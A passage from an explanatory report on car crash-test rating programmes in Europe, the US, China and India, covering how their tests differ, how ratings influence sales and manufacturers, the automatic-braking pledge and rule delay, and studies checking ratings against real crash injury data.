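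But Euro NCAP kept changing the tests that NHTSA was copying. NHTSA based its method on version 8.5 of Euro NCAP's pedestrian protocol, from October 2018. In May 2023, the month of NHTSA's proposal, Euro NCAP extended the limit of the head-test area from 2,100 mm to 2,500 mm, measured from the ground along the front of the car and up over the bonnet. In July it approved a better dummy leg, the aPLI, which has a mass on top to represent the upper body. NHTSA kept the old limit and the old leg, the FlexPLI, because it hadn't finished its own research on the alternatives. When NHTSA published its first results in September 2026, its method was based on a protocol almost eight years old.

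### Where the tests match and where they don't

China's two programmes show the same influences as those in the United States and Europe. C-NCAP, run by the state-owned research centre CATARC, has moved its tests closer to Euro NCAP's, while the insurance industry's C-IASI took its best-known crash test from IIHS. The table compares the main programmes. "Man" and "woman" mean dummies of an average man and a small woman.

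| Test | Euro NCAP and ANCAP | US NCAP | IIHS | Chinese programmes | How alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal crash | Half the front into a moving barrier, both at 50 km/h (THOR man, Hybrid III woman, two children); full width into a crushable barrier at 35 km/h (THOR man, two Hybrid III women) | Full width into a rigid wall at 56 km/h (Hybrid III man and woman) | 25% overlap with a rigid barrier and 40% with a honeycomb one, both at 64 km/h (Hybrid III man; woman in the back in the 40% test) | C-NCAP: moving barrier and full width; C-IASI: 25% overlap | Similar for C-NCAP and Euro NCAP, and for C-IASI and IIHS; otherwise different |
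| Side crash | Moving barrier at 60 km/h and pole at 32 km/h (WorldSID man) | Moving barrier at 62 km/h (ES-2re man, SID-IIs woman) and pole at 32 km/h (SID-IIs woman) | Moving barrier at 60 km/h (two SID-IIs women) | C-NCAP: barrier and pole, with WorldSID; C-IASI: barrier, with SID-IIs | Same pole speed in Europe and the US, different dummies; no pole test at IIHS |
| Pedestrian impact | Heads and legs at 40 km/h, with the newer leg | Heads and legs at 40 km/h, with the older leg | None | Both: heads and legs | Similar, but absent at IIHS |
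| Automatic braking | For cars, motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians | For cars at 40–80 km/h, or up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too weakly, and for pedestrians | For cars, motorcycles and trailers at 50–70 km/h, and for pedestrians | Both | Similar; no cyclists or motorcycles in US NCAP |
| Lane support | Scored in points | Pass or fail | None | C-NCAP | Similar purpose, different scoring; absent at IIHS |
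| Driver monitoring | Up to 25 points | None | Only in a separate rating of partly automated driving | C-NCAP | Mostly absent in the US |

The European and American pole tests have only partly converged. Both slide a car sideways into a narrow pole at 32 km/h, but Euro NCAP uses a dummy representing a man and NHTSA uses one representing a small woman. The dummies' heads and ribs are at different heights, so a side airbag that works for one may be in the wrong place for the other.

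Frontal tests have become less similar since 2020, when Euro NCAP switched from the 40% overlap crash it had shared with IIHS to a crash against a moving barrier. It made the change so that it could also measure how much damage a car does to the other vehicle.

Some differences disappear because a programme drops a test. NHTSA's unusual rollover rating depends partly on a violent steering manoeuvre called the fishhook. In 2026, NHTSA proposed removing the manoeuvre because it believed the test had achieved its original goal, according to *USA*, a notice from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland.

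### Why the American programme didn't copy everything

One reason is that Americans drive different vehicles. Many pickups and large SUVs have bumpers more than 500 mm above the ground. NHTSA's dummy leg has no upper body, so a bumper that high knocks it towards the ground without bending it much, and the car scores better than it should. Euro NCAP's older protocol used a different device for these vehicles. NHTSA decided instead to give no points for any part of a bumper above 500 mm.

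Carmakers and IIHS largely opposed this, because makers would have little reason to improve a truck that couldn't pass anyway. Honda said passing would be nearly impossible. It was right about the original proposal, under which a truck with no points for the lower leg would have needed 21.6 of the remaining 22.5 points, or 96%. Under the final weights, such a truck needs 21.6 of the remaining 27, or 80%, which is still hard but might be possible for a well-designed truck.

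Programmes also choose barriers to match local traffic. IIHS hits cars from the side with a barrier of about 4,200 pounds (1,900 kg) to represent an SUV. WardsAuto reported that Euro NCAP had increased the mass of its frontal trolley from 1,400 kg to 1,500 kg in 2026 because European cars were getting heavier. If American and European cars become more alike, the programmes' barriers may too, but a barrier that averaged the two would represent neither region's traffic well.

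NHTSA rejected one part of Euro NCAP's method for a different reason. Carmakers had learned to exploit it. Euro NCAP finds the edges of the bumper test area by bringing a flat vertical plate, angled at 60 degrees to the car's centreline, up to each front corner. Some makers moulded small bumps into the lower trim so that the plate touched the car closer to the middle. NHTSA found designs in which this cut the test area to as little as 40% of the car's width. It chose the UN pedestrian regulation's gauge instead, which is harder to exploit. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Honda and Tesla supported the change, but Rivian preferred Euro NCAP's method for consistency.

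American procedure also slows copying. NHTSA publishes a proposal, considers the comments (more than 2,800 in this case) and explains its decision, while Euro NCAP can revise a protocol without any of this. Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, told WardsAuto that NHTSA is "hamstrung" because it is a regulator whose decisions must pass through a divided Congress. But he overstates the role of Congress, which doesn't vote on each test and in 2021 ordered NHTSA to proceed with its changes.

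Existing law may also conflict with a foreign test. An American standard limits bumper damage in low-speed collisions, which encourages stiff bumpers, but soft ones are safer for pedestrians' legs. Honda and Hyundai raised this concern, and NHTSA replied that cars can satisfy both, citing a 2016 hatchback that met the American standard and scored 4.41 out of 6 in the European lower leg test. This example shows that it is possible, but is little evidence of how hard it would be for a pickup.

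Pride may also play a part, although the only evidence is how people talk. Matthew Avery, Euro NCAP's director of strategic development, told WardsAuto that American cars' crash protection is "well below our standards", especially for pedestrians. When NHTSA published its first pedestrian results, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called the American ratings "the gold standard", and the announcement didn't mention that the pedestrian tests came mostly from Europe.

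### The case for one set of tests

Carmakers argue for similar tests mainly on grounds of cost. When tests differ, a maker that sells the same car in several markets has to crash more prototypes, buy more dummies and sometimes design different parts for each programme. The law firm Covington expected NHTSA's 2024 changes to reduce costs for makers that sell in both America and Europe, because the tests had become more alike. Ford, General Motors, Honda, Hyundai, Rivian, Tesla and Volkswagen all asked NHTSA to follow Euro NCAP's pedestrian procedures as closely as possible.

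Carmakers can find an almost identical test nearly as troublesome as a completely different one. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told NHTSA that it appreciated the attempt to align with Euro NCAP but asked for a delay, partly because carmakers couldn't yet see how the American procedures would differ.

The industry's support for harmonization had limits. Most commenters wanted NHTSA to extend the area for head tests to 2,500 mm, as Euro NCAP had just done. The larger area would also protect cyclists, whose heads tend to hit further up the car. Honda, Hyundai and the Alliance preferred to stay at 2,100 mm. They argued that automatic braking would slow cars before they hit anyone, so fewer heads would land that far back. This may be true, but the 2,100 mm limit was also easier to meet. Honda and the Alliance didn't always choose the easier option, though. On the bumper gauge, they supported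 a method that would test more of the car.

Buyers benefit from common tests as well. A programme that reuses another's results, as ANCAP does, can rate more cars for the same money. Makers also find it harder to sell a weaker version of a car in one country when people can compare its result directly with those elsewhere.

### The case for keeping several

If every programme ran the same crashes, they would all miss the same weaknesses. Suppose a weakness has a 40% chance of showing up in one programme's tests. Three programmes with unrelated tests would have a 78% chance of finding it between them (1 − 0.6³), while three with identical tests would still have about 40%. Real programmes' tests are partly alike, so the gain from variety is smaller, but a different test can still reveal new problems. In its 25% overlap test, IIHS found serious problems with luxury cars whose makers had been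 preparing for other frontal crashes for years.

Carmakers also find it harder to design around several different tests than around one. Van Ratingen said that for 30 years programmes had mostly relied on "single point" tests, with one speed and one overlap, and that they needed to move away from designs optimised for those points (CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*). Carmakers gain less from such a design when a second programme runs a different crash. Euro NCAP is trying to get the same benefit within one programme by varying the speed and the size of the occupants in computer simulations.

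Differences between programmes' tests are most useful when the programmes test the same cars. American buyers can look up both US NCAP and IIHS ratings for many models, and Chinese buyers can look up both C-NCAP and C-IASI ratings. European buyers gain less from IIHS's small overlap test, because the car they are considering may not be sold in America or may have a different structure there.

Programmes could satisfy both cases by sharing dummies, targets and measuring methods while still choosing different crashes. Most of makers' needless expense comes from differences in equipment and procedure, such as two foam cars or two ways to mark a bumper, which reveal little about safety compared with crashes that load a different part of the car or involve a different person. Programmes could also agree on when to update shared equipment, which would have kept NHTSA from adopting a dummy leg that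 Euro NCAP was already replacing.

### Five stars in one country and five in another

Comparing stars across programmes can mislead, because the same dummy reading can lead to quite different ratings even when programmes have similar names and share equipment. Suppose a driver's head hits something hard in a frontal crash and the head injury criterion (HIC) is 780.

| Programme | What a HIC of 780 means |
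|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | No points for the head, since the limit is 700; the car can't get five stars |
| IIHS | Marginal for the head, since poor starts above 840 |
| US NCAP | A 14% risk of serious head injury; with the nearly 4% that the neck formula always adds, three stars at most for the driver |

The US car could still get four or even five stars overall, because NHTSA averages the driver's result with those for other seats and other crashes. The three crashes also differ, so a car that records 780 in one might record 400 in another.

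The stars don't cover the same things either. In the United States, a car can get five stars even if it fails the pedestrian tests or has no driver monitoring, whereas in Europe both affect the stars. Global NCAP rates adult protection with a method based on Euro NCAP's, but its stars for adult protection don't cover everything in Euro NCAP's overall rating, so five of them are not equivalent to five European stars.

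Ratings from ANCAP and Euro NCAP are the main exception. For ratings issued since 2018, a buyer can reasonably treat five stars from either programme as the same, provided the ratings are from the same year and the car has the same equipment in both markets.

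## How ratings move manufacturers, and how they interact with law

A manufacturer can legally keep selling a car with a poor rating, so the rating changes the car only if the manufacturer expects to gain or lose something by it. Buyers may prefer a better-rated rival, and the manufacturer may want an award to advertise. Companies that buy cars in bulk may refuse models below a certain star rating. Insurers may charge less for a safer car, and newspapers may print pictures of one that collapsed. Most of the evidence on these incentives concerns buyers.

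### What a good rating does to sales

Well-rated cars may sell well simply because they are good cars, so the rating's effect on sales is hard to measure. Duong and Scott (2025) avoided this problem in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* by using changes in the criteria for IIHS's Top Safety Pick awards. In 2018, for example, a car needed at least an acceptable grade in a test that hadn't counted in 2017. A car could therefore lose its award even though its grades stayed the same.

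The study used new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019 and held constant each car's grades in all eight tests, the model, and how well its make was selling in each city and year, so any remaining difference in demand should come from the award. It estimated that an award raised demand for a model by about 11%, which would increase a market share of 0.6% to about 0.66%.

For a $30,000 car that sells 50,000 a year, an 11% increase in sales would mean 5,500 more cars sold and $165 million more revenue a year. Even after the cost of building the extra cars, that would pay for a lot of engineering. Many of the extra sales come from rivals, however, so the advantage should shrink as more models win the award, and a maker would then need the award mainly to avoid losing sales.

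Duong and Scott applied criteria from earlier years, which no longer decided the award, and found no significant link with current sales. This supports their estimate, but the check isn't very precise because the criteria changed only a few times. Buyers outside Texas may behave differently. The 11% includes the effect of any extra advertising that followed an award.

*Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) used a different method on national sales from 2013 to 2017 and also found that buyers favour cars with an IIHS award. Buyers responded to the award but not to the more detailed grades behind it, so a maker has a strong reason to reach the award's threshold and much less reason to exceed it. In the paper's simulation, replacing the award with a precise score would cut sales of some award winners, and raise sales of some safer cars without an award, by up to half.

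IIHS has also looked for an effect on sales by surveying dealers. It announced the Volvo S60's good result in the small overlap test on 14 August 2012. According to *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test*, dealers who reported their figures sold 41% more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before, and 18% more Volvos overall.

A second survey, *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, compared the Subaru Forester, which did well in the test, with the Jeep Patriot, which did badly. Sales of the Forester rose by 14% in the week after its result, while sales of the Patriot fell by 2%. Among Subaru dealers, 77% said customers had mentioned the maker's recent crash tests, compared with 12% of Jeep dealers.

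One week's sales, from dealers who chose to report them, are weak evidence, and the increase may not have lasted. Still, the Patriot's buyers hardly seem to have noticed its bad rating. Adrian Lund, then president of IIHS, concluded in its *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* that "safety sells". The surveys support him on good ratings, but they don't show that bad ratings put buyers off.

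Television coverage may not be enough to change sales either. *Crash test dummies* found that broadcasts of IIHS crash tests on NBC's programme *Dateline* affected neither market shares nor stock prices. The study suggests that the way the programme presented the tests may partly explain this. Awards also have an advantage over broadcasts, because dealers can advertise them for months.

### Advertising, fleets and insurers

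Many buyers hear about ratings second-hand. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005) noted that other publications, such as Consumer Reports, use NHTSA's test results in their safety assessments. Manufacturers also publicize good results. In 2008, Ford crashed a Taurus, a Top Safety Pick, into a wall at 35 mph and displayed the wreck at the New York auto show (Automotive Fleet's *Ford Displays Crash-Tested Taurus and Its Crash-Test Dummies* (2008)).

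Fleet purchasing rules could put strong pressure on manufacturers, because a company that insists on five stars won't buy a four-star car even at a discount. It is hard to say how many sales such rules affect. Duong and Scott give a single figure for all buyers, so we can't tell from their study whether fleets respond more strongly than families do.

There is also little evidence that insurers reward safer cars with lower premiums. In 2016, Jack Salzwedel, an insurance executive who chaired IIHS's board, said that wider use of automatic braking would let insurers study its effect on their losses, "so that more insurers can explore offering discounts" (IIHS (2016)). This suggests discounts were still far from standard. Insurers have probably had more influence by paying for IIHS's tests than by adjusting premiums.

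The strongest evidence is therefore that ratings influence manufacturers by raising demand for cars that win an award, through both buyers' own interest and advertising. There is less statistical evidence that bad publicity influences them, but in several cases a maker changed a car soon after a poor result.

### Cars that makers changed after a poor result

The Kia Carens, a family car sold in India, first got three stars for adult protection from Global NCAP. When the programme tested it again under stricter rules introduced in 2022, the car got zero stars because of high forces on the driver's neck. Kia responded immediately by changing the restraint systems, and the car got three stars again in the next test. Global NCAP had expected better, since the car had six airbags as standard.

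The zero-star test car dated from May 2023, and the improved version went into production that December. Two cars that look the same could therefore offer very different protection, depending on when Kia built them. Global NCAP published the vehicle numbers at which the change took place, so owners can check which version they have.

On the same day, Global NCAP gave the Honda Amaze two stars for adults, down from four under the older rules. It said Honda had not taken the opportunity to add more safety features. Only Kia changed its car, although both makers faced the same programme and the same kind of publicity.

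In Europe, the Ford Tourneo Courier got three stars in 2024. It had scored no points in the full-width crash test because it protected the rear passenger's head poorly. Ford improved the rear restraints, and Euro NCAP raised the rating to four stars. The curtain airbag in Chery's TIGGO 7 didn't deploy correctly. Chery worked on it, but it came unclipped in the retest. The TIGGO 7 and its larger sister model, the TIGGO 8, lost points and got four stars instead of five.

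These cases are better evidence of cause and effect than sales figures, because the maker took only months to change the specific part that had done badly. They don't show how common such changes are, because programmes tend to publicise the makers that respond. Many poor results probably lead to no change until the next redesign.

### How automatic braking spread

NHTSA's strongest evidence that ratings work is the spread of driver assistance systems that meet its criteria. The share of vehicles with such a system for forward collision warning rose from about 6% in 2011 to 92% in 2023, or about seven percentage points a year. For automatic braking, the share rose from under 5% in 2017 to over 80% in 2023, or more than twelve points a year.

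But makers had also promised to fit automatic braking. In September 2015, NHTSA and IIHS challenged the industry to make it standard without waiting for a law. By March 2016, 20 makers with more than 99% of the American market had agreed to fit it to virtually all cars and light trucks up to 8,500 pounds by September 2022, and to heavier ones up to 10,000 pounds by September 2025. Consumer Reports helped monitor their progress.

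Lowy's *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (2016) reported that automatic braking was standard on 17 of the 194 most popular models and optional on 71, so more than half didn't offer it. Two years later, about half of the vehicles the 20 makers produced had it, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reported that all 20 had reached the 95% target.

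The makers got there at very different speeds. These are shares of the light vehicles each one produced, with early figures from NHTSA and later ones from IIHS:

| Maker | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi | 73% | Over 95% | Over 95% |
| BMW | 58% | 99% | 99% |
| Subaru | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| General Motors | 20% | 73% | 98% |
| Nissan | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Ford | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 75% | 99% |
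| Porsche | 0% | 70% | 96% |

General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover and Porsche each raised their share of cars with autobrake by about 25 points in the final year. Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Chrysler cars, had gone from 43% to more than 95% in the year before (IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022)). A deadline can explain these late jumps more easily than ratings can, because a check mark was worth as much in 2019 as in 2023.

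Figures for heavier pickups and vans, which had a deadline three years later, support the same conclusion. In 2023, General Motors had automatic braking on 98% of its lighter vehicles but only 6% of its heavier ones. Ford had it on 78% of its heavier vehicles and Stellantis on 47%. The comparison isn't conclusive, because IIHS also tends to leave the heaviest vehicles out of its ratings, so their makers had less to gain from a good result.

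### What the pledge didn't require

The pledge set a low standard for automatic braking systems. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, a system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph passed, although it would still hit the obstacle with 36% of its original energy. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said in 2016 that the standard was so low that it would save few lives, if any. IIHS estimated that such systems would reduce rear-end crashes by 40%. Both could be right, because most rear-end crashes aren't fatal.

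NHTSA's rating tests were harder to pass than the pledge's standard. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the rule that made automatic braking compulsory, the agency reported that about 90% of new vehicles built in 2022 had some form of it. Vehicles making up only about 65% of projected sales for that model year passed the rating programme's tests. So roughly a quarter of new vehicles had automatic braking that met or nearly met the pledge but did not pass the rating tests.

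This gap helps separate the two influences. The pledge can explain why nearly every car got the equipment, but not why the brakes on most cars performed better than the pledge required. The pledge also didn't require pedestrian detection, but IIHS had included it in its award criteria for several years, and by 2023 a typical new car had it.

Falling costs would have encouraged makers to fit automatic braking anyway, since the same camera and radar can serve other functions. Makers that sell in Europe also had to consider Euro NCAP's tests. And from 2021, when Congress ordered NHTSA to require automatic braking, every maker knew that it would eventually need a better system. Nobody can observe the same market without these influences, so the rise to 80% doesn't measure the ratings' effect. It seems likely that the ratings improved the systems' performance and encouraged some makers to fit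 them early, while the pledge got the slower makers to follow.

Two more NHTSA cases suggest where ratings stop working. Stability control and systems that show the driver what is behind the car were each in only about 70% of vehicles while they were part of the rating programme. Both have since left the programme, and ratings might have raised that share further had they stayed. Still, a programme that relies on buyers will have trouble with the last third of the market, where many buyers care more about price than safety.

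### Zero stars in India

India shows what ratings can do where legal requirements are weak, though much of the record comes from Global NCAP, which has an interest in showing that ratings work. In October 2013, Global NCAP crash-tested five Indian models at a laboratory in Germany, and it published the results in Delhi the following January. The Maruti Suzuki Alto 800, Hyundai i10, Ford Figo, Volkswagen Polo and Tata Nano all got zero stars for adult protection.

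Volkswagen immediately decided to make two airbags standard on the Polo, and that version got four stars (Autocar Professional, *Zero stars for all Indian cars in latest Global NCAP crash tests*, 2016). Others attacked the tests, including the Nissan executive Andy Palmer, who called them "absurd" at the Geneva motor show in March.

Nissan's Datsun Go and the Maruti Suzuki Swift got zero stars that November. Global NCAP wrote to Nissan's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, and asked him to withdraw the Datsun. The Indian makers' association, SIAM, accused the programme of "scaremongering". Maruti Suzuki's chairman, R. C. Bhargava, argued that adding safety features would make the roads less safe, presumably because higher prices would keep more families on motorcycles. This argument deserves a serious answer in a country where many people can barely afford a car, but it doesn't justify selling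 new cars with bodies that collapse in a crash.

Other makers were more receptive. Toyota promised within days to make airbags standard in all its cars in India, and eight months later reported that its sales had risen 19%. Global NCAP lists this among its successes, but without a figure for the rest of the market, we can't tell how much the airbags contributed. In March 2015, after meetings with Global NCAP, Datsun confirmed that the Go would get better steel and front airbags.

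Improvements could be narrow. Renault reinforced the body of its small Kwid after a zero-star result, but when Global NCAP tested the new version in 2016, it got zero stars both with and without a driver's airbag. Inspectors found that Renault had reinforced only the driver's side. In 2017, the Indian version of Renault's Duster got zero stars without an airbag and three with a driver's airbag. Latin NCAP had given the same model four stars, with a larger airbag than the Indian car's.

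In November 2014, Krishan Pal, a junior transport minister, said that safety should be required in cars sold in India, not just in exports. The ministry's top official called the results "a wake-up call to industry". In December, another minister told parliament that crash tests would become compulsory once India had the laboratories for them. In August 2015, a court in Assam temporarily stopped the sale there of cars that failed crash tests.

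India made frontal and side crash tests mandatory for new models on 1 October 2017, and a further stage followed two years later. It required a driver's airbag from July 2019 and two front airbags in every new car by the end of 2021. A draft rule would have required six airbags, but the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, withdrew it in September 2023.

Officials made several of their commitments at Global NCAP's events or in response to its results, so the tests probably at least brought these laws forward. But it would be too much to say that Global NCAP caused them. A cabinet minister, Gopinath Munde, died in a car crash in Delhi in June 2014, and a popular television programme took up car safety that October. The government also had to finish building its laboratories.

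The ratings rose as well. The Tata Nexon became the first Indian car with five stars in December 2018. When Global NCAP reached its fiftieth Indian model in February 2022, the latest four cars all got four stars for adult protection, although two of them had unstable bodies. The programme still tested only a frontal crash at the time. It introduced stricter rules that July, and the Carens and the Amaze got lower ratings under them, which suggests that some earlier stars had been too easy to earn. Global NCAP also complained that some global brands performed worse in India than in other markets.

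India's programme, Bharat NCAP, published its first five-star ratings, for the Tata Safari and Harrier, in December 2023. By then the law no longer allowed the weakest designs in new models, and makers such as Tata had come to want high ratings. David Ward of Global NCAP's parent charity credited "regulatory push and market pull" together. The order of events supports him. Volkswagen and Toyota acted years before the law required it, but individual models improved at different rates, and only the law put two airbags in every new car.

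### When the law comes first

Indian crash tests and American automatic braking were both part of ratings before they became law. A rating programme can try out a test, find its faults and show that makers can pass it, all without making any car illegal. In 2024, NHTSA used this kind of evidence to justify its braking rule, reporting that many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided hitting both a car and a pedestrian dummy, even at higher speeds than its test procedures then required.

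Another reason the agency gave for not leaving pedestrian braking to the ratings was that buyers may be less willing to pay for a feature that usually protects someone else. This is a good argument in principle, but pedestrian detection spread under IIHS's awards, which suggests that buyers, or at least makers, respond to an award even when it is partly for protecting other people.

By contrast, EU law has required speed assistance on new types of car since 2022, so Euro NCAP no longer needs to use ratings to persuade makers to fit it. It can concentrate on telling buyers how well the system works, including whether it reads speed signs correctly. Its 2026 assessment checks this on public roads.

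ETSC welcomed the new tests but insisted that voluntary ratings are "not a substitute for legislation". It wants the European Commission to use the tests as a blueprint when it next revises vehicle safety law. If the Commission does so, the ratings will have built on the existing legal requirement for speed assistance and then helped to raise it.

### Rating results as a reason to delay a law

The American braking rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, is far more demanding than the 2016 pledge. NHTSA's 2023 proposal would have required cars to avoid hitting another car at speeds up to 50 mph without the driver braking, and up to 62 mph if the driver was also braking. The final 2024 rule also requires cars to avoid pedestrians in the dark. It gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

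That November, NHTSA corrected and clarified parts of the rule in response to petitions but denied the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). On 24 November 2026, it proposed moving the compliance deadline to September 2031 for most makers and September 2032 for small ones.

NHTSA based this partly on its preliminary rating tests of 2025 cars, in which the cars had trouble at high speed and in low light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency also asked for evidence about cars that brake when there is nothing in the way, which could cause a crash.

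Critics replied the same day. Cathy Chase, who heads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers, called the extension "an unnecessary delay" in the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). She pointed out that the industry already had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars had some form of automatic braking. She also found it odd that the government was speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking too. The National Consumers League (2026) also condemned the proposal.

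The 90% figure is Chase's weakest point. It includes systems that only have to meet the pledge, and a system that slows a car from 25 to 15 mph does much less than one that stops it from 50 mph. Self-driving cars aren't a close comparison either, since they may have more sensors than ordinary cars.

Her argument about time is stronger. A test of 2025 cars shows what makers had achieved four years before the law required them to meet the standard. NHTSA would need to show that they couldn't close the gap by 2029, and its announcement doesn't give figures for how many cars failed or by how much. NHTSA also has to explain why it found the higher performance practicable in 2024, based on cars that were already several years old. Both findings can be true if many cars can pass some of the time but few can pass every time, which would make the detailed results very important.

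NHTSA has a reason to read the same test results differently for a rating and for a law. A rating test that half of all cars fail is useful because it helps buyers choose between them. When the agency postponed its new ratings in 2025, it said most cars didn't need to pass at the start. It couldn't say that about a safety standard, because manufacturers can't sell cars that fail one once it takes effect.

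Using ratings data in this way creates an awkward incentive, because makers as a group may get more time if their cars do badly. Each maker still wants the check mark for itself, though, and there is no evidence that any has held back on purpose. The delay would also do harm even if makers keep improving, since NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year.

The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication in the Federal Register to comment. NHTSA already uses the tougher braking tests in its ratings of 2027 cars, so the number that pass will give an early sign of whether makers need the extra two years. That sign will be incomplete because makers don't have to submit the cars that fail.

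## Checking ratings against real crashes and against cars built to the test

When more cars pass a crash test, carmakers have at least learned to pass it. To find out whether fewer people die, researchers have to match ratings with records of real crashes. This is difficult because a driver's survival depends on more than the car's design.

### Why simple death rates mislead

Counting deaths per million registered cars of each model is a poor way to check crash ratings, because the count also depends on how often each model's drivers crash. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, a technical report for NHTSA, explained this problem using cars from model years 1985 to 1987. The Volvo 740/760 had 60 deaths per million cars a year and the Chevrolet Corvette had 520. Corvette drivers were more likely to crash, so this nearly ninefold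 difference overstates how much more dangerous the car was in a crash.

Adjusting for drivers' age and sex and for the size of the car helps only partly. After IIHS made these adjustments, the Chevrolet Nova still had 95% of the expected deaths and the four-door Toyota Corolla had 70%, although the two were essentially the same car. The design therefore can't explain this difference of about a quarter. Since a good rating might well reduce deaths by about as much, such figures can't show whether it does.

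Newer cars also complicate the comparison, because they tend to have better ratings but also have different equipment and owners, and traffic changes over time. According to *The effects of vehicle redesign on the risk of driver death*, for example, the risks from driver behaviour and road conditions in the United States improved little from the early 1990s until the recession of 2007. Researchers whose data spanned the recession could easily have credited car design with lives that the recession saved.

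### Comparing two drivers in the same crash

One way around these problems is to compare the two drivers in a collision between two cars. However fast or carelessly either was driving, both are in the same crash. Researchers sort the crashes by who was hurt and calculate:

relative risk = (both drivers hurt + only the rated car's driver hurt) ÷ (both drivers hurt + only the other driver hurt)

Suppose both drivers are hurt in 40 crashes, only the rated car's driver in 60, and only the other driver in 100. The relative risk is (40 + 60) ÷ (40 + 100) = 0.71, so the rated car's driver was hurt 29% less often than the other driver. The formula doesn't use crashes that hurt neither driver, which helps because those crashes often go unrecorded. The other cars are a sample of everything on the road, so every rated model is compared against the same mix of cars.

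The result still needs correcting for mass, because when two cars collide, the lighter one's speed changes more. If a 1,500 kg car and a 1,300 kg car meet head-on at a combined speed of 100 km/h and lock together, the heavier car's speed changes by 46 km/h and the lighter one's by 54 km/h. In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks*, Lie and Tingvall (2002) estimated that each 100 kg changed the risk of injury by 7%.

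A heavy car gains from this twice, because its weight makes the crash milder for its own driver and more violent for the other driver. If the rated car in the example is 100 kg heavier than its average opponent, multiplying 0.71 by 1.07 removes the extra harm to the other driver and gives 0.76. Multiplying by 1.07 again removes the protection the weight gives the car's own driver, and the result is 0.82. Weight therefore accounted for more than a third of the apparent advantage. The second correction makes the figure comparable with a crash into a fixed barrier, where extra weight gives no advantage. A buyer might prefer the figure without the second correction, since the extra weight does protect the person inside.

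### Euro NCAP's stars in Swedish and British crashes

Lie and Tingvall applied this method to Swedish police reports from January 1994 to March 2000. For comparison they used unrated cars from model year 1994 or later, so that the rated cars wouldn't look safer just because they were newer. The table gives their results for severe and fatal injuries.

| Cars | Crashes | Relative risk before correction | With the effect of mass removed |
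|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 1,227 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 226 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 267 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

A straight line fitted to the corrected figures for the rated cars gives a reduction of about 12% per star. The stars made no difference for minor injuries.

The four-star result rests on only 59 crashes. Lie and Tingvall give it a standard deviation of 0.03, but a standard formula for matched pairs gives about 0.10 from the same counts, so the data can't reliably distinguish four-star cars from three-star ones. Taken together, the three- and four-star cars did clearly better than the rest.

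Three years later, *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings* (Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2005) again found a 12% reduction per star in severe and fatal injuries. It found a 7% reduction per star in death or long-term disability, and no link between stars and injuries overall. Leaving out minor neck injuries, which Euro NCAP's ratings didn't reflect at the time, strengthened the link with serious consequences.

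Later police and insurance records also covered five-star cars. Compared with two-star cars, five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of any injury, a 23% lower risk of serious or fatal injury and a 68% lower risk of death, though the last figure is very uncertain (±32 percentage points). The 23% reduction works out at about 8% per star, somewhat less than the earlier 12%. In every comparison, the benefit was larger for worse injuries, as one would expect from tests that imitate severe crashes.

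*Real-world performance of vehicle crash test* (Segul-Gomez, Lopez-Valdes and Frampton, 2010) examined 1,259 British cases from 1996 to 2008 in which the crash resembled Euro NCAP's tests, and found no significant relationship between a car's scores and death or serious injury. For serious head injuries in frontal crashes, drivers of cars rated one of the worse colours for head protection had 0.6 times the odds of drivers of the best-rated cars. The plausible range ran from 0.2 to 1.7, so the worse-rated cars could be a good deal safer or a good deal more dangerous. The study is a reason not to treat the Swedish figures as settled, but it couldn't have detected a benefit of 12% per star.

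### Head-on collisions and the American ratings

Kahane's own study took a similar approach but looked at deaths instead of injuries. He found 396 head-on collisions between cars from model years 1979 to 1991 in which both drivers wore seat belts, at least one died, and NHTSA had tested both models or close equivalents.

He first calculated how many drivers would be expected to die in each car, given its weight and the driver's age and sex. For example, in fatal collisions between 3,000-pound cars driven by 20-year-old men and 2,500-pound cars driven by 50-year-old women, his formulas predicted 10.8 times as many deaths among the women as among the men.

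He then compared expected deaths with actual deaths. In 125 of the collisions, one car's dummy had recorded a chest deceleration above 56 g in NHTSA's test and the other car's dummy had recorded 56 g or less.

| Chest reading in NHTSA's test | Drivers who died | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Above 56 g | 80 | 68.2 |
| 56 g or less | 74 | 77.6 |

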